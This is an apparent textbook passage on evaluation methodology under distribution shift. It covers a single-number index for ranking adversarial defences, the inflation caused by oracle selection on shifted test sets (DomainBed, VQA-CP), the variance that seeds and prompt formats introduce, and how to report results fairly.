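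Sometimes a curve has to be reduced to one number. A developer who trains 200 configurations overnight needs a rule that a program can apply to discard most of them. A table comparing 50 models on ten datasets has no room for 500 curves. A weighted average is also exactly the right measure for a buyer who knows how often each severity occurs, because the weights then describe the conditions the product will face and can be checked.

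Weights based on how often each size of change occurs are harder to justify for deliberate attacks, because the attacker chooses the size and may prefer whichever one works. A limit on the size of the change, based on what people would notice, is easier to defend.

### The Defense Optimality Index

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed the *Defense Optimality Index*, a single number for ranking defences without choosing a radius. For each picture, they take the smallest harmful change found for each model and keep the largest of these across the models. These distances, $d^*_i$, describe an imaginary model that matches the best defence on every picture. A model's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve. The index runs from 0 to 1, though the published tables give it in percent.

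They integrate every curve up to the radius where the imaginary model's accuracy reaches zero, and no model has a larger distance than $d^*_i$ on any picture. The integral therefore cuts off none of the distances, and by the identity above

$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i d^*_i}.$$

Because the denominator is the same for every model, the index ranks models by the average size of the smallest change that harms them, just as the ACR ranks them by the average size of change they are guaranteed to withstand. Adding a defence to the pool can lower the other models' scores but can't change their order.

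The index avoids two of the ACR's faults. It has no probit to give easy pictures extra weight, so each extra unit of distance counts the same. It also depends little on the computing budget. Scionis and colleagues calculated it with searches of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries to the model, for four distance measures on two datasets, and six of the eight rankings were the same at all three budgets.

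Averaging the distances still lets long distances on some pictures compensate for failure on others. If one model has a distance of 1 on every picture, and another is wrong on half of them (a distance of 0) but has a distance of 2.1 on the rest, the second model ranks higher with an average of 1.05.

The constant classifier is a problem here too. No change can make it wrong on a picture it gets right, so its distance there is infinite. Adding it to the pool would make the denominator infinite, and every ordinary defence would score zero. Capping distances at the largest possible change wouldn't help much. Under $\ell_\infty$ that is 255/255, so a constant classifier that is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10 would average 25.5/255. A real defence would need an average distance more than three times the usual test radius to beat it, and those in the pool probably fall well short.

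None of the 30 defences in the pool is constant, so their published order isn't affected by this. But the weight on large radii does affect the ranking. On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ distance, a defence trained against $\ell_1$ changes came 14th of 20 at the reference radius of 0.5, with 62.2% accuracy, and third on the index, with 73.9. Another defence scored 70.3% at the reference radius but only 59.5 on the index. The $\ell_1$-trained defence does hold up better under large changes, so its high rank isn't an error, but it is the right choice only for someone who expects such changes. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise looking at where along the curve robustness matters, because the area under the curve doesn't show this.

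The evaluator also has to choose the index's distance measure. The defence that ranked first under $\ell_\infty$ was in the bottom half under each of the other three measures.

Stopping the integral at a radius where people would still give the same label would remove most of the weakness. The area would then be the average of $\min(d_i, \varepsilon_{\max})$, so no picture could contribute more than $\varepsilon_{\max}$. With a limit of 8/255, the constant classifier would average 0.8/255 on CIFAR-10. The best defence in the pool classifies 67.9% of pictures correctly at that radius, so it would average at least 5.4/255. But the evaluator would have to choose a radius again, which the index was meant to avoid.

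## Choosing the configuration on the shifted test set

Before drawing or averaging a robustness curve, a developer has to decide which of many trained configurations to report. A *selection rule* is the procedure for picking that configuration, including which data it uses. *Oracle selection* uses data from the shifted test distribution, which a developer preparing for an unknown shift wouldn't have. The chosen model's score then overestimates its performance on unfamiliar data, partly because of luck on the test items and partly because the choice used information about the shift.

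### Luck

Suppose a developer trains 20 configurations that are all exactly 70% accurate on the shifted distribution, and tests each on 1,000 items. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/1000}$, or 1.45 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

$$1.87 \times 1.45 \approx 2.7 \text{ points}.$$

The developer reports about 72.7% for a configuration that would score 70% on new items.

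In practice all 20 configurations answer the same items, so their errors aren't independent. As in any paired comparison, only items that some configurations get right and others get wrong can separate them. If exactly one of any two configurations is right on a share $D$ of the items, the expected excess for the best of $k$ equally good configurations is about

$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{D}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $c_k$ is the average highest value among $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. Independent errors at 70% accuracy give $D = 2\times0.7\times0.3 = 0.42$, and the formula returns the 2.7 points above. Configurations of one network usually agree much more often than that.

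| Configurations tried | $c_k$ | Excess, independent errors ($D=0.42$) | Excess, $D=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of configurations and halves when the test set is four times as large. A developer can remove it by testing the selected configuration once on new items from the same shifted distribution.

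### Information

Real configurations differ in their true accuracy. Suppose the 20 accuracies on the shifted distribution follow a bell curve around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that ID accuracy doesn't predict them. Without shifted data, the developer can do no better than a random pick, which has an expected accuracy of 70%. Selecting on shifted data lets the developer pick a configuration that really is better on this shift.

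If $\sigma$ is the standard error of a score and $\tau$ is the spread of the true accuracies, the winning score exceeds 70% by $c_k\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$ on average. A fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of that excess is luck, and the rest is a real gain. The amounts below assume independent errors.

| Shifted test items | Luck (points) | Real gain on this shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
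| 1,000 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.6 |

A larger test set removes luck from the choice of configuration but makes the choice fit this shift even better. The resulting accuracy is correct for this shift but doesn't reliably predict accuracy on a new one, where the developer would have to choose a configuration without data from that shift.

Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green, is an extreme case. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset. The dataset's makers flipped a quarter of the labels, so a model that reads the digit's shape can score only about 75%. Colour matches the label for 90% of the images in one part of the data, 80% in a second and 10% in a third. If the first two parts are the training data, a model that uses only colour scores about 85% on ID validation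 and 10% on the shifted test, while a model that uses shape scores 75% on both. Selecting on ID validation therefore gives the wrong model. Ten labeled images from the third part would almost always be enough to pick the right one, so even a strict limit on shifted data wouldn't prevent selecting on it.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much the selection rule matters. Researchers had proposed many methods for training on data from several *domains*, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. Some researchers did not report how they chose their settings, so readers could not rule out that they had used the test domain to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared testing program, and ran nine methods on seven sets of images. Each time, they held out one domain for testing and trained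 on the others.

They tried 20 random configurations for each method and test domain, and applied three selection rules to them:

- *Training-domain validation* picks the configuration with the highest accuracy on held-out examples pooled from all the training domains. This is ordinary ID validation.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains each configuration several times, each time without one of the training domains, and tests it on the missing one. It picks the configuration with the best average and retrains it on all the training domains.
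- Oracle selection picks the configuration with the highest accuracy on examples from the test domain.

They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. These are the average accuracies on the test domains for five of the nine methods. The last four try, in different ways, to make a network rely on features that behave alike in every training domain.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
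|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |

When all methods used the same selection rule, none beat ordinary training by more than a point. But switching from training-domain validation to oracle selection raised the average over all nine methods by 2.3 points. A paper that tuned IRM with oracle selection and ordinary training with training-domain validation would report that IRM wins by 2.2 points. With the same rule for both, IRM wins by 0.3 points under oracle selection and loses by about a point under each of the other rules.

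Even IRM's 0.3-point win depends on Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 70.2% with oracle selection and ordinary training scored 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind on average. With training-domain validation, which doesn't use the test domain, IRM lost its advantage on Colored MNIST, scoring 51.8% against 52.0% for ordinary training.

Luck explains little of the oracle's advantage, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose configurations on a fifth of the test domain's images and measured accuracy on the rest. Lucky scores on the images used for choosing therefore don't inflate the measured accuracy.

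Oracle selection can also understate what a method can do. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only 20 queries to the test domain, one for each configuration, so they may have missed a better configuration. They also tested only the final version of each network, so the oracle couldn't choose when to stop training. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, ordinary training scored lower with the oracle (67.1%) than with training-domain validation (67.5%).

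*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* concludes that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting its configuration, because this choice is part of learning and needs its own assumptions about the shift. The paper also asks researchers to label results as "oracle" when they used test-domain data to select the configuration, and to state how they limited access to that data.

### Leakage without an explicit oracle

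DomainBed's rules don't keep out all information about the test domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can choose the range of settings to search. If they narrow it to values that worked on the test domains in earlier experiments, even a search that uses only ID validation starts with information from those domains.

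To measure how much oracle selection can add, they trained networks on three domains of a dataset and tested them on three others, then swapped the two groups. They did this for two large datasets. Choosing a separate configuration for each test domain with the oracle raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points over ID validation. When one configuration had to serve all three test domains, the gain shrank by 35 to 79%, to between 0.04 and 0.72 points. A configuration that suits several shifts is harder to find than one that suits a single shift, so they recommend testing every trained model on several domains.

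These gains include some luck, because the researchers took the highest test score without measuring it again on new images. The largest gain, 1.26 points, came from a dataset with about 15,000 images per domain. At 75% accuracy, luck in choosing among 20 configurations would add about 0.7 points if each were tested on different images, and less here because they share the same ones. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from information about which configuration works better on the shifted data.

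Pretrained weights can also give a model information about the test domain. Most networks in these comparisons start with weights trained on ImageNet's labeled photographs. If the test domain also contains photographs of common objects, the network may do well because of what it learned from ImageNet, not because the training method generalises. Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer and so relies more on the pretrained features.

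| Test data and starting weights | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS photographs, ImageNet labels | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS sketches, ImageNet labels | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| Office-Home, ImageNet labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| Office-Home, ImageNet pictures without labels | 43.4 | 57.3 |

Learning more from the training domains helped a great deal on sketches but not on photographs. Linear probing lost its advantage on Office-Home when the starting weights came from training on unlabeled pictures. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend using such weights, or no pretraining, to compare training methods.

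Feature distortion may also explain the results. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features, so linear probing could outperform fine-tuning even if the pretraining data contained nothing specific to the test domain. But the pattern across photographs and sketches still shows that test accuracy can come mainly from pretraining.

Some of the ten methods changed rank under the new procedure. Fishr fell from third to eighth or sixth, depending on the network, and RSC rose from seventh to second. But a large change in rank can reflect a small difference in score, since only 0.4 points separated second place from seventh in one of the new rankings. The new procedure also changed the number of test domains and the size of the search, which may have affected the ranks. Strong pretraining is an advantage for someone building a product, but it is a problem when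 a researcher credits its effect to a training method.

### VQA-CP

In the VQA-CP test, the usual answers to questions about pictures differ between training and testing. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, examined how researchers had used the test and found that high scores often came from exploiting how it was built.

The creators sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words. They grouped the questions of each type by answer, then randomly assigned each whole group to the training or test set. The answer frequencies in one set are therefore roughly the inverse of those in the other. For example, if most training questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "yes", most such test questions have the answer "no". The creators provided no validation set, and most researchers used the test set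 to choose their settings.

To show how easily a method could exploit this, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that doesn't use the picture. It counts how often each answer occurs for each type of question in the training data, then guesses at random with those frequencies inverted. If the training answers were 80% "yes" and 20% "no", it guesses "yes" 20% of the time. It scored 83.25% on the shifted yes/no questions, while the best published method in their comparison scored 72.78%. It also scored 49.30% on questions whose answer is a number, which was a record. It scored almost zero on all other questions.

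They then tested a more realistic method. They showed a neural network each training question a second time with a random picture, and penalised it for confidence in the original answer, since the new picture no longer supported it. This penalty is a regulariser, and a setting $\lambda$ controls its strength. They held out 8,000 training questions as an ID test.

| Penalty | ID, all questions | Shifted, all questions | Shifted, yes/no | Shifted, number | Shifted, other |
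|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| $\lambda = 5$ | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 |
| $\lambda = 12$ | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

The highest earlier overall score in their comparison was 52.01%. A researcher who chose $\lambda$ by the overall shifted score would pick 12 and report a new record, while the same method with $\lambda=5$ would have scored just below the earlier best.

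Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 12 raised accuracy on the shifted test by 4.2 points and lowered it on the ID test by 5.0. The stronger penalty is therefore better only if the share $w$ of real use that resembles the shifted set is above 54%. The whole gain came from yes/no and number questions, where a network can score higher by avoiding the usual training answers. On the other questions, which are much harder to guess, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The weaker penalty may have brought some real improvement, since it raised accuracy on those harder questions by 2 points over no penalty.

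Researchers usually checked ID accuracy too, but most retrained the model on VQA v2 first. Each question in VQA v2 comes with two pictures that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common, and inverting the training frequencies changes little. After retraining on VQA v2, the network with $\lambda=5$ scored 59.22% and the one with $\lambda=12$ scored 57.24%, so the loss appeared to be 2 points instead of 5. The effect was even stronger for random guessing. Inverting the frequencies cut its ID accuracy on yes/no questions from 70.1% to 55.4%, but after retraining the two versions scored 65.6% and 64.1%. Retraining breaks the requirement that a paired evaluation test the same trained weights on both sets.

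Holding out part of the training set for testing exposes the problem at once. More test questions wouldn't have helped, because inverted guessing would still score about 83% on questions collected and split the same way. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same model on both the held-out questions and the shifted test set, and concentrating on the questions that are hard to guess. They also want future tests to include several kinds and strengths of shift, so that no single trick works on all of them.

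### How well does ID validation choose?

The simplest alternative to the oracle is ID validation, and in DomainBed it was the better of the two rules that don't use the test domain. It works if the configurations keep roughly the same ranking under the shift, even if they all get worse.

Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, tested this on biological data. For each task they trained 48 configurations of a small network and ranked them by validation loss and again by loss on the shifted data. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.44 and 0.77 for predicting molecular properties, including a version with a deliberately constructed shift. It was 0.19 for predicting how cells respond to drugs absent from the training data, and 0.01 and −0.10 for two tasks about protein variants.

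A correlation near zero can mean that no network predicts the shifted data well, or that better networks exist but aren't selected by ID validation. On one protein task, in 18 of 20 repetitions, none of the usable networks predicted the shifted data better than the plain average of the training data, so no selection rule could have found a good one. On the other protein task, the networks selected by ID validation had a typical squared error of 22.9, while the best available had 20.6. Every shifted variant in that task was fitter than all the training variants. The best networks for this shift were four times as wide as those selected by ID validation and used about twice the learning rate. More validation data from the same range of fitness wouldn't have revealed this.

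The researchers also tried choosing the configuration by properties of the trained network, such as how sharply its loss rises when the weights change. This didn't reliably help. On the first protein task, one such measure beat ID validation in all 20 repetitions, but only by choosing networks in which nearly all the units had stopped responding. Their almost constant predictions had a low squared error but were useless for ranking the variants.

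Failing to choose the best configuration doesn't always lower the score much. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), which compares ways of training networks to outline structures in medical images, reports that in five of six searches, the configuration with the best validation score wasn't the best on at least one shifted test set. But for polyp images, the configuration chosen by validation score was also the best on average over three shifted sets, and the differences on individual sets were too small to distinguish from noise. For skin images, the chosen configuration scored 0.002 below the best on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting how often validation misses the best configuration exaggerates the problem when several are nearly equal.

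Losses were larger in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which tests networks on new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a shape and a colour that each appeared in training, but never together. Models chosen by ID validation were on average 9.26% less accurate than the oracle's choice. The oracle took the best test accuracy at any point during training, so the difference includes some luck. Using a validation set made from one held-out combination usually led to worse choices than ID validation.

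There is also a mathematical limit. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider two possible rules behind the data that nearly agree on the training range and diverge outside it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical difference between the rules within the range, $\sigma$ the noise in each measurement and $n$ the number of measurements. For any test that uses only these data, the probability of identifying the correct rule, in whichever of the two cases is harder for the test, is at most

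$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With a difference of 0.01, noise of 1 and 1,000 measurements, this is 56%, barely better than tossing a coin. Reaching 95% would take at least 108,000 measurements. The limit applies to every kind of ID validation, however clever. It doesn't show how often real tasks contain such pairs of rules, and it disappears when the noise is small or the data are plentiful.

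### Leaving out a training domain

In DomainBed, leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than ID validation, even though it seems closer to the real problem because it tests each configuration on a domain missing from its training data. With ordinary training, accuracy was 3.2 points lower on average. Most of that difference came from Colored MNIST, where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. On the other six datasets, the drop averaged about 0.8 points. Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so leaving one out means training on a single domain, which gives no evidence about whether the relationship between colour and label can change.

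Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tried to build a better rule. He trained 64 configurations for each of eight tasks, looked at all their accuracies on the test domains, and used these results to design the rule. It keeps the 16 configurations with the best ID validation scores and tests them on left-out training domains. For each configuration, it subtracts the standard deviation of accuracy across those domains from the average, then picks the configuration with the highest result. This favours configurations that do well on all of them.

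He then fixed the rule and tried it on 14 test domains from two new datasets. It beat ID validation by 0.097 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five domains and worse on nine, with differences ranging from +2.7 to −4.3 points.

This separation of design and testing matters because a selection rule can itself be chosen by oracle selection. A researcher who tries ten rules on the same benchmark and reports the best has used the test domains to choose the rule, even if each rule looks only at training domains. Zaveri's result doesn't prove that the two rules are equally good, since gains and losses of more than half a point both remain plausible. Leaving out domains also takes more compute. With three training domains, scoring each configuration takes three training runs instead of one, and with nine it takes nine.

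### A separate validation shift

Some developers can reserve data from another hospital, region or camera for choosing the configuration, as Koh and colleagues did for WILDS. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared this approach with in-distribution validation on patients' records and chest X-rays.

In one experiment, models predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital from records that included an added false clue. The clue matched the outcome for 90% of patients on average in the training regions, 50% in the validation region and 10% in the test region. The score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. With ordinary training, the configurations chosen by in-distribution validation scored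 0.305 because they relied on the clue. Those chosen on the validation region scored 0.678. A model trained without the clue scored about 0.87, so better selection recovered only part of the lost performance.

The advantage disappeared when the clue was weaker, matching the outcome for 70% of training patients, where the two rules gave 0.694 and 0.697. On unmodified X-rays, with the test set from a hospital outside the United States, choosing by ID validation gave 0.862 and choosing by the separate validation set gave 0.845, a difference little larger than the variation between repetitions. The researchers had also set the false clue's strength in the validation region between its strengths in the training and test regions, which a developer can't do without knowing which shift to expect.

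Aguilar and colleagues had a similar success when they asked a program to choose among four ways of representing the input for learning a sine wave. Validation data from just outside the training range led to the right choice in all 300 trials, while cross-validation within the range did so in 81.3%. The conditions were favourable because the right representation was among the four candidates and the wrong ones began to diverge as soon as the data left the training range.

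Choosing settings on one shift can also lead to the wrong choice for another. Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, trained networks to tell handwritten 3s from 5s on red and blue digits, chose settings on purple digits and tested on green ones. For their best method, the chosen setting correctly classified 81.9% of green digits, but another setting reached 88.1%. Purple is a mixture of the two training colours, so it may be a poor guide to green. Some of the 6-point difference is luck, since 88.1% was the highest of 40 scores.

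Some developers choose a configuration by its accuracy on a minority group in the validation set for which the usual shortcut fails, such as cows photographed on sand. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods of correcting shortcuts when such groups were very small, and found that having so few examples made the choice of settings unreliable. For example, if a group has 20 examples and every configuration's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 20 configurations would look about 19 points better than it is, on average, if their errors were independent.

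Li, Wu and colleagues rebalance the validation set to make up for the lack of shifted data. They train a network to recognise features that differ between the training domains, such as colour. They match each validation image with another that has similar features but a different label, so a shortcut based on those features no longer helps. Using balanced data for both training and validation raised average accuracy on Colored MNIST to 71.2%, close to the limit of 75%. This result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better selection. The method also needs at least two training domains in which the shortcut differs.

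### Limiting queries and showing every configuration

Limiting the number of evaluations on the shifted test set helps less than one might expect. By the formulas above, trying 20 configurations instead of 100 reduces both the gain from luck and the real gain from information by only about a quarter. On Colored MNIST, a developer could learn everything they need from a single comparison between a model that uses colour and one that uses shape.

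Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention adding random noise to each accuracy before the developer sees it. The noise makes it harder to fit the quirks of particular test items over many rounds. It doesn't prevent the developer from choosing a configuration that fits the shift, because a 65-point difference between two models is still visible despite the noise.

Publishing the ID and shifted accuracy of every configuration lets readers apply their own rule for choosing one, as the earlier table of training radius against test radius does. Lewis and colleagues published all 40 settings of their best method. On green digits, 13 of them scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 8 beat the chosen setting. Validation on purple digits had therefore ruled out the useless settings but was less good at ranking the good ones. Readers could not have learned this from the 81.9% alone.

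Such tables don't show which configuration a developer should have picked, and a reader who quotes the highest score is choosing the configuration by its test results, which is called oracle selection. Averages over all configurations are also hard to interpret because adding a few very poor settings to the search lowers them. A paper still needs a stated rule, fixed before the test, for choosing its main result.

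### Oracle selection as an upper bound

Oracle results are useful if researchers label them as such. They can show whether a method failed because training never produced a good model or because the selection rule didn't pick it. On Colored MNIST, IRM's 70.2% shows that some of its configurations had learned to use shape, so a better rule could help. A better rule could not help on the protein task, where no usable network beat a constant prediction. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle results for this purpose, as a step towards a complete method, but not for ranking methods.

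The oracle result is an upper bound only for the configurations tried and the versions of each network available to the oracle, as the Office-Home result shows. A fair comparison gives every method the same number of tries and the same access to shifted data. Researchers should test the chosen configuration on items they didn't use to choose it, and report its ID accuracy too. In the VQA-CP example, reporting ID accuracy would have revealed that the record came with a 10-point loss on ordinary questions.

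Sometimes a developer has labeled data from the place where people will use the model. A hospital might label 200 of its own cases before installing a diagnostic program, choose a configuration with half of them and test it on the rest. This is ordinary validation, and the result is a fair, if imprecise, estimate of accuracy at that hospital. It isn't evidence about how the program would do at a hospital that hasn't labeled any cases.

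## Repeated training runs, changed prompts and what gets reported

Training the same configuration with two different seeds gives two different models. The seed fixes random choices such as the starting values of some weights and the order of the training examples, and nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. The choice of seed often makes little difference to ID accuracy, but it can make a large difference to shifted accuracy.

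### One language model fine-tuned 100 times

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the natural language inference dataset MNLI. The runs used the same examples and pretrained weights, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the last layer.

The shifted test was HANS, where simple rules fail. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words. By that rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The table gives the 100 models' accuracies in percent.

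| Test items | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ID) | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 | under 0.5 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| HANS, extra phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| HANS, all five kinds that defeat the word rule | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |

Depending on the seed, a researcher who trained a single model could have reported anything from 0% to 66% accuracy on the HANS sentences that swap subject and object. Guessing would score 50%. The seed mattered only for some kinds of item, as nearly every model failed on the passive sentences.

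According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the 100 models fall into two groups. On items where the word rule fails, one group used sentence structure and the other mostly ignored word order. An average over both groups may describe few of the models.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models with about the same ID performance. These models may follow different rules that agree on ID data, like "go to the coin" and "go right" in CoinRun, so we can't distinguish them with an ID test. In the earlier cases where a shortcut raised ID accuracy, training favored the shortcut in every run, so repeated runs should fail in the same way. When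 the training procedure is underspecified, which models fail can depend on the seed.

In one experiment, 50 ResNet-50 networks were trained on ImageNet with different seeds, and BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, was fine-tuned 30 times. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The altered images are from ImageNet-C at severity 5.

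| Test set | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the ResNet-50 accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 networks would differ by about 11 points on pixelated images and half a point on ImageNet. In-distribution (ID) accuracy didn't detectably predict which networks would do better on the altered images. This is compatible with "accuracy on the line", where models with higher ID accuracy also have higher accuracy on shifted data, because that pattern appears across models whose ID accuracies differ by tens of points.

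Some of the variation between runs comes from chance on the particular test items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's test-set error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of its error over the whole distribution was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation would reappear on new items.

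D'Amour and colleagues checked for this kind of luck. The ResNet-50 networks' accuracies on ObjectNet varied more than expected if errors were randomly distributed among the networks (p = 0.002), but their ImageNet accuracies did not (p = 0.20). Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ID test, even after allowing for the smaller number of photographs from that camera.

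### Newer repetitions

McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating BERT's pretraining as well would increase the variation. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained the same small network 278 times with different seeds, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The shifted test mixed cities from the two groups.

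The networks' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, and their median in-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning was 89%, but their accuracy on the shifted test ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 networks with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 best on the shifted test. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually had a much smaller effect.

To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two poor networks to copy a good network's internal representation of the cities. This raised their shifted accuracy to 27% and 28%, while training them to imitate the good network's outputs left their shifted accuracy at about 7%. The reported accuracies are the highest reached at any point during fine-tuning. This is a form of oracle selection, but it applies to every run, so it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on a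 frontier model, where every extra pretraining run would be very expensive.

Repeated fine-tuning takes less compute than repeated training from scratch. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every combination, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

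Conclusions about small differences are less secure. The researchers behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), who trained models to reason in Greek, dropped five draft conclusions after repeating their training with three seeds. The models always reasoned in Greek, but their accuracy varied too much to support the comparisons. The researchers estimated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. A standard approximation gives similar numbers. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ the true difference between two methods, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level takes about

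$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

seeds per method. Their estimates correspond to a $\sigma$ of about 5 points. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds.

### Repeating the same request

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, and they can't always control the randomness in its answers. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) notes that OpenAI's interface has no seed setting for GPT-5.2, so the researchers sent each of 1,200 prompts per task five times and measured how much the answers varied.

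Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this for 15 models working as agents. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs on task $t$, its consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2.$$

A task's consistency score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0.36 if four runs out of five succeed. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. Using few runs also inflates the score. A task on which the agent succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability, measured by consistency and their other metrics, had improved much less than accuracy.

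### Changing only the prompt

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed prompt details such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after a word like "Passage". With ten formats for each of 53 tasks, the median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest difference they found was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

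Format changes also affected rankings. In a comparison of the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, when one model led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under another format 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals, so sampling error is unlikely to explain most of them.

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, the accuracy of three open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, varied by 18 to 29 points. Any of the models could rank first, depending on the character. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with a question mark and 78.6% with an @ sign, but its average was 69.3%, so the worst result was far from typical.

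Some of the variation between prompts comes from the scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, or accept only one wording of the answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. With this scoring, the average rank correlation between templates for four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

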